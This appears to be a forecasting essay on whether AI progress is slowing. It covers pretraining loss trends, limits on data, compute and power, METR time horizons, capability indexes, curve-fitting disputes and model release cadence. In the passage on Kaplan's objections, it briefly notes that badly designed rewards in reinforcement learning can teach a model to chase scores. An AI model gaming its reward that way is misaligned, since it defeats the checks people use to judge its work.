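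He links certain losses to specific abilities. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and he writes that a model with a loss of about 0.76 suddenly began to produce groundbreaking results. He expects other important abilities to appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, believes the account but points out that it doesn't prove the lower loss caused the breakthrough, because much else about the models was improving at the same time.

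### The sudden fall in 2026

The most surprising feature of OpenAI's data is how quickly the loss fell in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Going from a model with a loss of 0.76 to one with a loss of 0.69 would take a little over five months at the later rate, compared with more than three years at the earlier rate.

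OpenAI's own explanation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, is mainly its long-term investment in research and computation, with automation playing a smaller part. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests instead in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problems around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity within a few months. If so, the average rate over the whole period, a little under 0.05 a year, is a better guide than either line. It would put 0.69 about a year and a half after 0.76.

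Part of the pattern could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord worries about this, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. The chart also may not correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens, made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new method used 10 per cent fewer tokens for the same code, a model as skilled as GPT-4 would score 1.01 instead of 0.91, because each token would contain more information. The change could hide real progress in 2024, but it couldn't explain a steep fall in 2026 among models that all used the new method.

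Measuring loss per byte of text would remove this problem, because the result doesn't depend on how a company divides the text into tokens. Microsoft suggested this measure for other companies. It tested its own model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's code with the same tokens and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol.

gw's explanation seems the most likely to me­rit priority, because it needs only ordinary engineering and fits what was already known about OpenAI's delays. But even a one-off catch-up is evidence that pretraining still pays. OpenAI put more work and computation into it, and the loss fell a long way.

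### Progress that the loss doesn't register

Between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed, yet its models improved greatly. This was the main objection to Pachocki's measure from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. In his reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and explained that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports his comparison of loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

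| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o, with practically no change in loss. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, scored 130, 133 and 140 with nearly identical losses.

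The table also suggests that larger-scale pretraining worked for GPT-4.5, the model whose disappointing results as Orion set off the scare of 2024. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, and neither was a reasoning model. But scaling up pretraining produced a smaller gain than reinforcement learning did, at a much higher cost.

Reinforcement learning also has diminishing returns to computation. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts for its early reasoning models that raising a score from 20 to 80 per cent took about 100 times as much thinking time, or about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Such large increases were possible at first because developers were starting from almost nothing. Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that reinforcement learning could not keep growing tenfold every few months once it used a large share of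 all training computation, which might happen within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training computation.

This matters for Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross one until they have reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He didn't name a first limit, and Exame notes that the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation, not a proposed cap. Kaplan objects that a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. It might also push developers to rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan would rather combine tests of finished models with outside auditors and other checks.

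Pachocki himself acknowledges the gap. According to Mint's *Explained*, the weaknesses he sees in the measure include that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their loss. He also expects loss to fall more slowly near the floor, while each small improvement brings a larger increase in intelligence. That is plausible but would be hard to disprove, because as long as nobody knows where the floor is, a slowdown could mean either that models are about to become much more capable or that they have stopped getting better.

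### How much text is left

Developers need more text as well as more computation to keep following the scaling law. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion) and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The estimate already allows for some repetition, since training on the same text up to four times works nearly as well as training on new text.

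How long the stock lasts depends on how developers divide computation between parameters and text. The usual rule, from Hoffmann and colleagues' work, is about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. But smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers often train a smaller model on more text. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens takes as much computation as training Chinchilla. On the corrected constants, the smaller model's loss is slightly higher, at 2.03 instead of 1.97, but each reply costs about a tenth as much. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports that frontier models use up to 100 times as much text per parameter as the rule recommends.

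The next table shows the largest training run possible with 300 trillion tokens. The last column is based on the assumption that developers start at 10²⁶ FLOP and increase computation fivefold a year, close to the historical rate.

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Computation (FLOP) | Years until text runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 3.5 |
| 200 | 1.5 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 2.0 |
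| 2,000 | 150 billion | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 0.6 |

So a company that wants small, cheap models could run out of text almost immediately, while one willing to train very large models has until about 2030. A company that ran out could still make progress for a while by making its models larger, but B/D^b would stop shrinking. With the corrected constants, a model trained on 14 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.886 with 700 billion parameters and 1.850 with unlimited parameters.

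Synthetic text might extend the supply, though how far is uncertain. Although Patel and Han say that the leading companies obviously use a lot of it, they didn't test whether it can enlarge a body of text without making the model worse. If it can't, they think the main driver of pretraining progress will stall, but they say they have no particular reason to expect this.

The usefulness of synthetic text depends largely on whether anything checks it. A model that writes a million essays mostly rearranges information it already has. But if it writes a million proofs and a program discards the invalid ones, the remaining proofs contain information the model didn't have, namely which of its attempts worked. Synthetic data should therefore be most useful in mathematics and coding, where reinforcement learning already works best.

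### Chips, power and money

Even with unlimited text, someone has to build and pay for the computers. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated the largest training run that each physical constraint would allow by the end of the decade. Its estimate for data is higher than the estimate for text alone because it also counts images, video and some synthetic data.

| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) | Relative to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
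|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ | 2,000 times |
| Chip production | 9 × 10²⁹ | 9,000 times |
| Data | 2 × 10³⁰ | 20,000 times |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 3 × 10³¹ | 300,000 times |

These central estimates have wide ranges, but their ranking is useful. Power ranked as the tightest constraint. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute later projected in *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) that the largest training runs would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, compared with the output of about one gigawatt from a large nuclear reactor.

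Epoch AI has since become less worried about electricity. *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argues that power is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre, so companies can afford expensive sources such as gas turbines on site or solar panels with batteries. That makes sense, since a company that has paid for the chips won't leave them idle to save on electricity. If power is available at a price, construction depends on whether investors will pay for the whole project.

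If computation per training run grows fivefold a year while chips give about 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, roughly their historical rate, the cost of a run grows about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a run that cost $1 billion in 2026 would cost about $150 billion in 2030 and more than $500 billion in 2031. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* (2025) projects computing clusters that cost more than $100 billion and training runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, if scaling continues.

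Revenue could pay for some of this, but few companies can attempt it. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts only five able to spend the billions a frontier model already costs, and says three of them have achieved little with it. It also estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, or four- to fivefold a year. Some of that growth came from one-off advantages. Existing chip factories could switch from gaming chips to AI chips, and huge amounts of digital text were available. As companies use up these advantages, further growth will depend on building new factories and power stations, which takes years. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that longer construction times would slow the growth of computation.

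Based on these estimates, human text is likely to run short first, for some companies within a year and for the rest by about 2030. That shortage limits only pretraining, so developers can put their computation into reinforcement learning instead. From around 2030, the combined cost of chips, power and buildings would limit total computation, including reinforcement learning.

### Getting more from the same computation

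Developers may not need to spend that much, because they keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months (range 5 to 14). Halving every 8 months means efficiency improves almost threefold a year.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often much less. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, so those Claude models used at most five times as much computation. If the computation needed to reach a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, training became about 38 times more efficient over those three and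 a half years, and better methods contributed far more than extra computation did.

Researchers disagree about where the efficiency comes from. Patel and Han trained small models using the methods and text collections publicly available in each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year.

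Their models used 10¹⁹ FLOP, one ten-millionth of the computation in a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Patel and Han caution that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from almost any text. Networks become unstable or run out of memory as they grow, and Patel and Han think the main value of better designs was to make very large training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment with small models can't measure.

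Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a closer connection between efficiency and scale. Earlier research had suggested that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Using small experiments and a review of other studies, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over older networks grows with computation. If that is typical, a halt in the growth of computation would also slow gains in efficiency, so effective compute would lose growth from both sources.

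### How to recognise a collapse in returns

If AI progress slows, people will argue about whether scaling has stopped working or companies have just stopped scaling. A large enough training run could settle this if the developer first used smaller runs to predict its loss. For example, the corrected constants predict that increasing Chinchilla's computation 100-fold should lower the loss from 1.974 to 1.886. If a well-run attempt with enough good text reached only 1.95, the scaling law would have failed.

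The loss could also fall exactly as predicted while the larger model proved no more useful than the smaller one, even after both had received the same reinforcement learning and the same computing time for each answer. That would be a more serious result for the optimists, because better prediction would no longer be producing better abilities. Reinforcement learning needs a similar test, in which the developer increases the computation for that stage alone and checks whether the model improves on new problems.

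One large training run falling short of the predictions wouldn't be enough to show that they fail at that scale, because large runs can go wrong for ordinary reasons such as software faults or poor data. At least two companies would need to get the same result after training on different text. If money or electricity had run short instead, the large run wouldn't have happened, and the smaller runs would still match the predictions.

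A company may also choose to delay training. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside the company can check this. If Anthropic's loss curve is flat over those weeks, the cause will be its decision to wait, not that more computation has stopped producing better models.

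The results published so far suggest that more computation is still producing better models. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. A proper test would also require Anthropic and OpenAI to publish the losses they predicted before training and the amount of computation they used.

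## Whether the measured trend is slowing

By November 2026, progress had not slowed on either of the main public measures of AI capability. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, was doubling faster than its long-run average, and the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had risen steadily for two years. People who still suspect a slowdown can reasonably argue that the early part of an S-curve would look much like these trends, and that progress on these measures may not carry over to the work people do.

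### Time horizons since 2019

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured 14 of the models. The table gives some of the new estimates.

| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon (minutes) | 95 per cent interval |
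|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

The estimated doubling time is shorter when the trend line starts later. It was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 (interval 107 to 161) and 89 days since 2024. Some of this apparent acceleration came from the new tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks made the trend line steeper by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raising the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent.

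But progress on the old tasks had also sped up. In August 2025, five months before the tasks changed, Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically.

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays its main results from The Information, a technology news site. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months (110 days). That rate falls between the two recent rates from January, so there is no sign of a slowdown. At that pace, models would reach tasks that take a person a working month, about 170 hours, after two more doublings, in the middle of 2027. Kwa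 and colleagues had predicted in March 2025 that AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years.

The length of the longest tasks is partly guesswork. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that were supposed to take eight hours or more, and most of the human times in the November update are also estimates.

Errors in the human times matter less for the trend than for the horizons themselves. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to test the effect of such errors. No variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10 per cent. The horizons were much less stable, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them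 by a factor of 2.3. METR also bases its human times only on successful attempts, and taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

The trend could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. Those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the newest models would get too little credit for completing them, so progress would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

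### The capability index

Steady progress appears as a straight line on the ECI. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's table of scores can be used to check whether the rise slowed during that period.

| Period | First and last model | Change in top score | Points a year |
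|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to June 2024 | GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 126.2 to 130.0 | 3.0 |
| September 2024 to August 2025 | o1-mini to GPT-5 | 136.6 to 150.0 | 14.8 |
| August 2025 to June 2026 | GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 | 150.0 to 162.5 | 14.9 |

The rates in the two later periods are nearly identical. The slow rate in the first row is less certain, because GPT-4's 90 per cent interval runs from 121 to 130, which is wider than the whole gain. The row also begins just after a large jump. A June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored only 113.

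A few months of little progress are weak evidence of a slowdown. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026, and the best score rose only 0.8 points over the next three months. That could have been mistaken for a plateau, but GPT-6 Astra then scored 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The interval for Claude Fable 5's score is more than 6 points wide, which is about five months of progress at the recent rate, so a real slowdown would need to last for most of a year before anyone could confirm it from the index.

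The overall score also averages over differences between subjects. Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of the index but 164 on the software engineering version, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167. Progress could stall in one of these fields while the overall index kept rising.

OpenAI's own version of the index has gone up slightly faster than Epoch's. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives OpenAI's rate as 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

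### A possible acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic seems to have sped up much more. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Anthropic partly redacted, reports METR's eleven-week review. According to Infobae, the company's internal capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate is between 1.3 and 3 times. METR is sure that faster growth in computation was not the cause. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considers that figure very uncertain.

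The estimate depends on models that the public can't use. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with the same pace before and after. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways and found a good fit when capability jumps with Mythos and then rises 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump from training a larger model might not happen again soon, while a faster underlying rate could continue, so the two explanations give quite different forecasts for 2027.

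Naam also objects that Anthropic had some catching up to do, and Epoch AI's scores suggest that this explains part of its progress. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was 3 points behind the best model. By June 2026, Anthropic's best public score had risen by 12.5 points and Claude Fable 5 was in the lead, so about a quarter of the gain went toward closing the gap. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding is hard to reconcile with METR's confidence about computation, unless most of the extra money was spent on something other than computation.

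Outsiders can't resolve the disagreement while the best evidence is secret. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. It also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to the normal pace would look like an acceleration. None of this is evidence that Anthropic's progress has slowed.

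### Why the early part of a curve can't show the ceiling

If the time horizon follows a logistic curve and has reached a tenth of its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by only a tenth, so a doubling time that began at 3.6 months would now be 4 months. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 extends about 20 per cent either side of its central estimate, so this change would be too small to detect.

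The horizon itself would also look normal, because it would be 10 per cent below a true exponential with the same beginning. For Claude Opus 4.5, that would be the difference between 320 minutes and about 356, both within the uncertainty range of 170 to 729 minutes.

Yet the plateau would be close. On a logistic curve, the ratio of capability to the room left below the ceiling grows exponentially. Capability rises from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it as that ratio grows ninefold, which takes a little over three doublings, or just under a year at the initial pace. Half the ceiling is the turning point, where absolute growth stops speeding up and starts to slow. Capability would reach nine-tenths of the ceiling about a year later. A nearby ceiling could therefore remain almost undetectable until about a year before the turning point.

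Faster progress doesn't make a nearby ceiling less likely either. Ord notes that a faster-than-exponential curve can also fit the data closely until progress nears an upper limit, and then stop fitting. If there is such a limit, faster progress would reach it sooner.

### A curve that put the turning point in 2025

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a sigmoid, or logistic S-curve, to METR's original time horizons for 15 models that were the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The fit puts the turning point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published. METR had earlier fitted the same kind of curve and got a turning point far in the future.

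They also proposed an explanation. In their view, the basic abilities that come from larger models and more text had been levelling off, and reasoning kept overall progress going. Their second model therefore multiplies two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Ge and colleagues modeled base abilities and reasoning as separate curves over time, with sizes set by γ₁ and γ₂. Reasoning counts as zero for models without it. When both curves were sigmoids, the turning point, after which growth slows, was 21 November 2024 for base abilities and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The team also tried exponentials and splines, which are flexible curves made of polynomial pieces.

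They compared the curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between predicted and measured horizons. The last column shows the square root of that error, which gives the size of a typical gap in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.37 | 5 |
| Two parts, both sigmoid | 203.69 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 |
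| Two parts, both spline | 511.80 | 23 |
| Two parts, both exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 |

The single sigmoid looks far better than METR's exponential, but the comparison strongly favours it. Ge and colleagues chose the sigmoid that minimised the sum of squared errors in minutes, which is also the measure used to compare the two curves. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, which minimises proportional errors instead. When errors are measured in minutes, the newest models largely determine the total because their horizons are the longest. Predicting 10 minutes for an early GPT-4 with a horizon of 5.4 minutes is nearly double the measured value, but adds only 21 to the sum. A 10 per cent error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a horizon of 173 minutes, adds about 300.

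Ge and colleagues also measured each curve's error on the same 15 models they had used to fit it. A curve with more adjustable parameters has an advantage in such a test, whether or not it predicts anything. They acknowledge these problems and say the comparison isn't fair. They wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they still consider continued exponential growth plausible.

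The single sigmoid can be tested against later models because it implies a ceiling. A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the turning point, which here is 6 June 2025. OpenAI's o3, released seven weeks before that date, had a horizon of 94 minutes on the original tasks, and xAI's Grok 4, released five weeks after it, had a horizon of 109 minutes. The curve must therefore pass through roughly 100 minutes at its turning point, which puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes.

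Claude Opus 4.5 appeared five days after the newest model in the paper's data. On the same original tasks, its horizon was 289 minutes, well above the supposed ceiling of about 200, though the wide interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes leaves some doubt. The horizon reported in November 2026 was a working week, or about 2,400 minutes, which is twelve times the ceiling and leaves very little doubt that it has been passed. METR has changed its tasks since the original estimates, and the January change alone added 55 per cent to GPT-5's horizon, but raising the ceiling by the same proportion would take it only to 310 minutes.

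The two-part model lasted longer because its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and levelled off only afterwards. The November update was therefore its first real test, and it showed that progress had not levelled off. Even METR's original trend line was too low, since a doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have given a time horizon of about nine and a half hours by then.

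Ge and colleagues also proved that when several technologies follow S-curves that start to level off at different times, and their effects multiply, the combined effect grows exponentially at first and then more and more slowly as one technology after another levels off. METR's doubling time has shortened since 2019, which doesn't fit this simple version but could fit one in which new technologies such as reasoning keep arriving. This is the part of their argument that later data haven't weakened. Extending the straight line on METR's chart amounts to predicting that developers will keep finding new methods when the old ones run out. They have so far, but the line doesn't show what the next method will be.

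### How the scale decides the shape

People can agree about every test result and still disagree about whether progress is exponential, because the answer depends on the measure. Ord gives the example of chess, where a 400-point lead in the Elo rating system gives a player expected odds of 10 to 1. A program that gains 50 points a year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, becoming ten times better every eight years.

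Measures of AI capability behave the same way. The table follows a hypothetical series of models that starts at 140 on the ECI and gains 14 points a year. It assumes that the time horizon doubles with every 5 points, as it did when Epoch AI launched the index. The horizon starts at one hour for simplicity. The benchmark scores come from Epoch AI's fitted curve for the ARC-AGI puzzles.

| Year | ECI | Time horizon (hours) | Benchmark score (per cent) | Gain in score over the year |
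|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 1 | 25 | – |
| 1 | 154 | 7 | 85 | 60 |
| 2 | 168 | 49 | 99 | 14 |
| 3 | 182 | 338 | 99.9 | 1 |

All the columns are correct, though the same progress looks steady in one, explosive in the next and almost finished in the last. Someone who cares about how often a product fails would look at the benchmark's error rate, which fell from 75 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent, while someone who wants to hand over whole projects would look at the hours.

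*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability can settle whether progress is exponential or stalling. That would require a scale on which each unit is the same increase in capability, just as each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. Test scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much.

Lewis is right that a claim of exponential growth must specify what is being measured. But a change of pace on a fixed scale is still informative. If the ECI had risen by 15 points in one year and 3 in the next, something would have changed, even if we didn't know how much capability a point represents.

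The curve for ARC-AGI also shows how quickly a test stops being useful. A model's score rises from 10 per cent to 90 per cent over about 21 index points. That takes 18 months at 14 points a year, and would take more than three and a half years at 6 points a year, the rate for models without reasoning. Tests that used to last years should therefore now last months, even if the people who write them are just as good at making them hard.

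Forecasts can become outdated just as quickly. The Think Fast test suite measures the length of task a model can complete without writing out any reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, its researchers predicted that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra's horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate can't be more precise because Astra solves nearly everything in the suite.

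### Real tasks inside OpenAI and Google

The most direct challenge to these trends comes from records of how AI companies use their own models. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares these records with forecasts based on benchmarks. At Google, models succeed 80 per cent of the time on research tasks that take a person about 9 minutes. The equivalent at OpenAI is 16 minutes, after Naam allows for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates that convert the ECI into a METR time horizon are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's, or roughly six to nine hours.

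Part of this gap exists because METR times newcomers to a project, whereas OpenAI's researchers are experts on their own projects. Naam notes that an expert who knows the work may be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gap would be three- to fourfold, or about seven months of progress at METR's latest rate. Naam adds that the *AI 2027* team knew about this problem and warned that benchmark times and real times could differ greatly. Their original scenario still overestimates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

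A constant gap wouldn't matter much for the trend, because seven doublings make up for a factor of 100. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He says OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. According to Faisal, the gap has roughly tripled since June.

The published data allow a rough check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Suppose the typical tasks in these groups took 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes. Fitting the kind of curve that METR uses to each month's two points gives these horizons:

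| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80 per cent | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

At METR's latest rate, a horizon would have grown 3.8-fold in those seven months. The 50 per cent horizon grew less but still doubled about every five months, while the 80 per cent horizon hardly moved. So Naam and his opponents could both be right about the same models. Agents got much better at long tasks they had almost always failed, but they did not become reliable.

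This calculation is fragile, especially in the bottom row. It extends a curve fitted to two points down to tasks far shorter than either, so the match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, the success rate would have risen less than the models' ability did.

The kind of task seems to matter as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models to users. The 80 per cent horizon therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks measured. If agents succeed on only 35 per cent of a third of the tasks, their average will stay below 80 per cent even if they succeed on all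 the others.

Critics had objected to METR's choice of tasks before Naam had these data. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* first criticizes the tasks as unrealistic, although it mentions that the AI Futures Project called the test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania prefers to judge AI by markets, and discusses Naam's chart in reply to a critic who had cited METR's horizons and the ECI as signs that very capable AI is close. The critic's best point is that several different measures are all rising quickly, but those measures consist mostly of tasks that a computer can mark, so their agreement is no evidence about work that a computer can't mark.

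METR tried to cover some of that work in its November update. According to Newsroom America, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments and failed to design an evaluation that METR's staff would use. Faisal adds that METR had rated every model's evaluation designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but now rated those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". People who see no ceiling would expect this kind of delayed improvement, but METR has too few tasks of this type to fit a trend.

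### A test that could settle the dispute

The disagreement has lasted because METR keeps its tasks fairly constant but takes few of them from real work, while OpenAI uses real work but lets the tasks change from month to month. A better test would use a fixed set of tasks from real work. An AI company could draw several hundred tasks at random from its researchers' past work, including badly specified ones, and keep them secret from the people who train its models. Researchers who know the projects would record how long each task takes. Every new model would attempt the same tasks, and experts would judge the results without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them.

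Other researchers at the company should also attempt some of the tasks. If they complete only 85 per cent, the remaining failures are due to the tasks themselves, and a model shouldn't be expected to do better. This would replace Naam's adjustment for impossible tasks with a measurement.

Such a test wouldn't need to be very large. Suppose a model succeeds on 46 per cent of the two- to four-hour tasks, as OpenAI's agents did in October, and its success rate falls with task length as theirs did. If the real-world horizon doubles every four months, the success rate on those tasks should reach about 77 per cent a year later. If the horizon doubles only once in that year, the rate should reach about 57 per cent. With 400 tasks, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, easily small enough to distinguish between these outcomes.

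The company would also need to report the 80 per cent horizon, using enough short tasks to measure it directly. If this horizon stayed near 16 minutes for another year while METR's grew tenfold, Naam would be right that the benchmarks no longer reflected the work. If it rose at a rate similar to METR's, the slow growth he found in 2026 probably came from the changing mix of tasks.

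## How often major models are released and how long each leads

Since 2024, the steady rise of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has mostly reached users in small steps a few weeks apart, rather than in one large step every few years. The best model available when a developer builds a product may therefore not stay the best for long.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected developers in June 2020. Language models remained a specialist interest until 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chat page that ran on an improved version, GPT-3.5. GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023, the same day that Anthropic released the first Claude. Google introduced its Gemini models that December.

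OpenAI has since released two more numbered generations.

| Model | Released | Months since previous generation | ECI score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 33 | 126 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 29 | 150 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 13 | 166 | 16 |

The wait for GPT-6 was less than half the wait for GPT-5, but the gain was a third smaller. The gain per year still rose, from about 10 points to about 15.

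Version numbers don't reliably show how much a model has improved. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, a score of about 152, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 four months later. That gain was about twice as large as the gain from GPT-5.5 Pro to GPT-6 Astra.

A better measure of the pace counts only the models that a company presented as its strongest or as the next in its main line. The table gives these counts, with the average days per release in brackets.

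| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 18 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 (183) | 3 (122) | 5 (73) | 5 (64) |
| Anthropic | 3 (122) | 3 (122) | 5 (73) | 8 (40) |
| Google | 2 (183) | 2 (183) | 2 (183) | 3 (107) |

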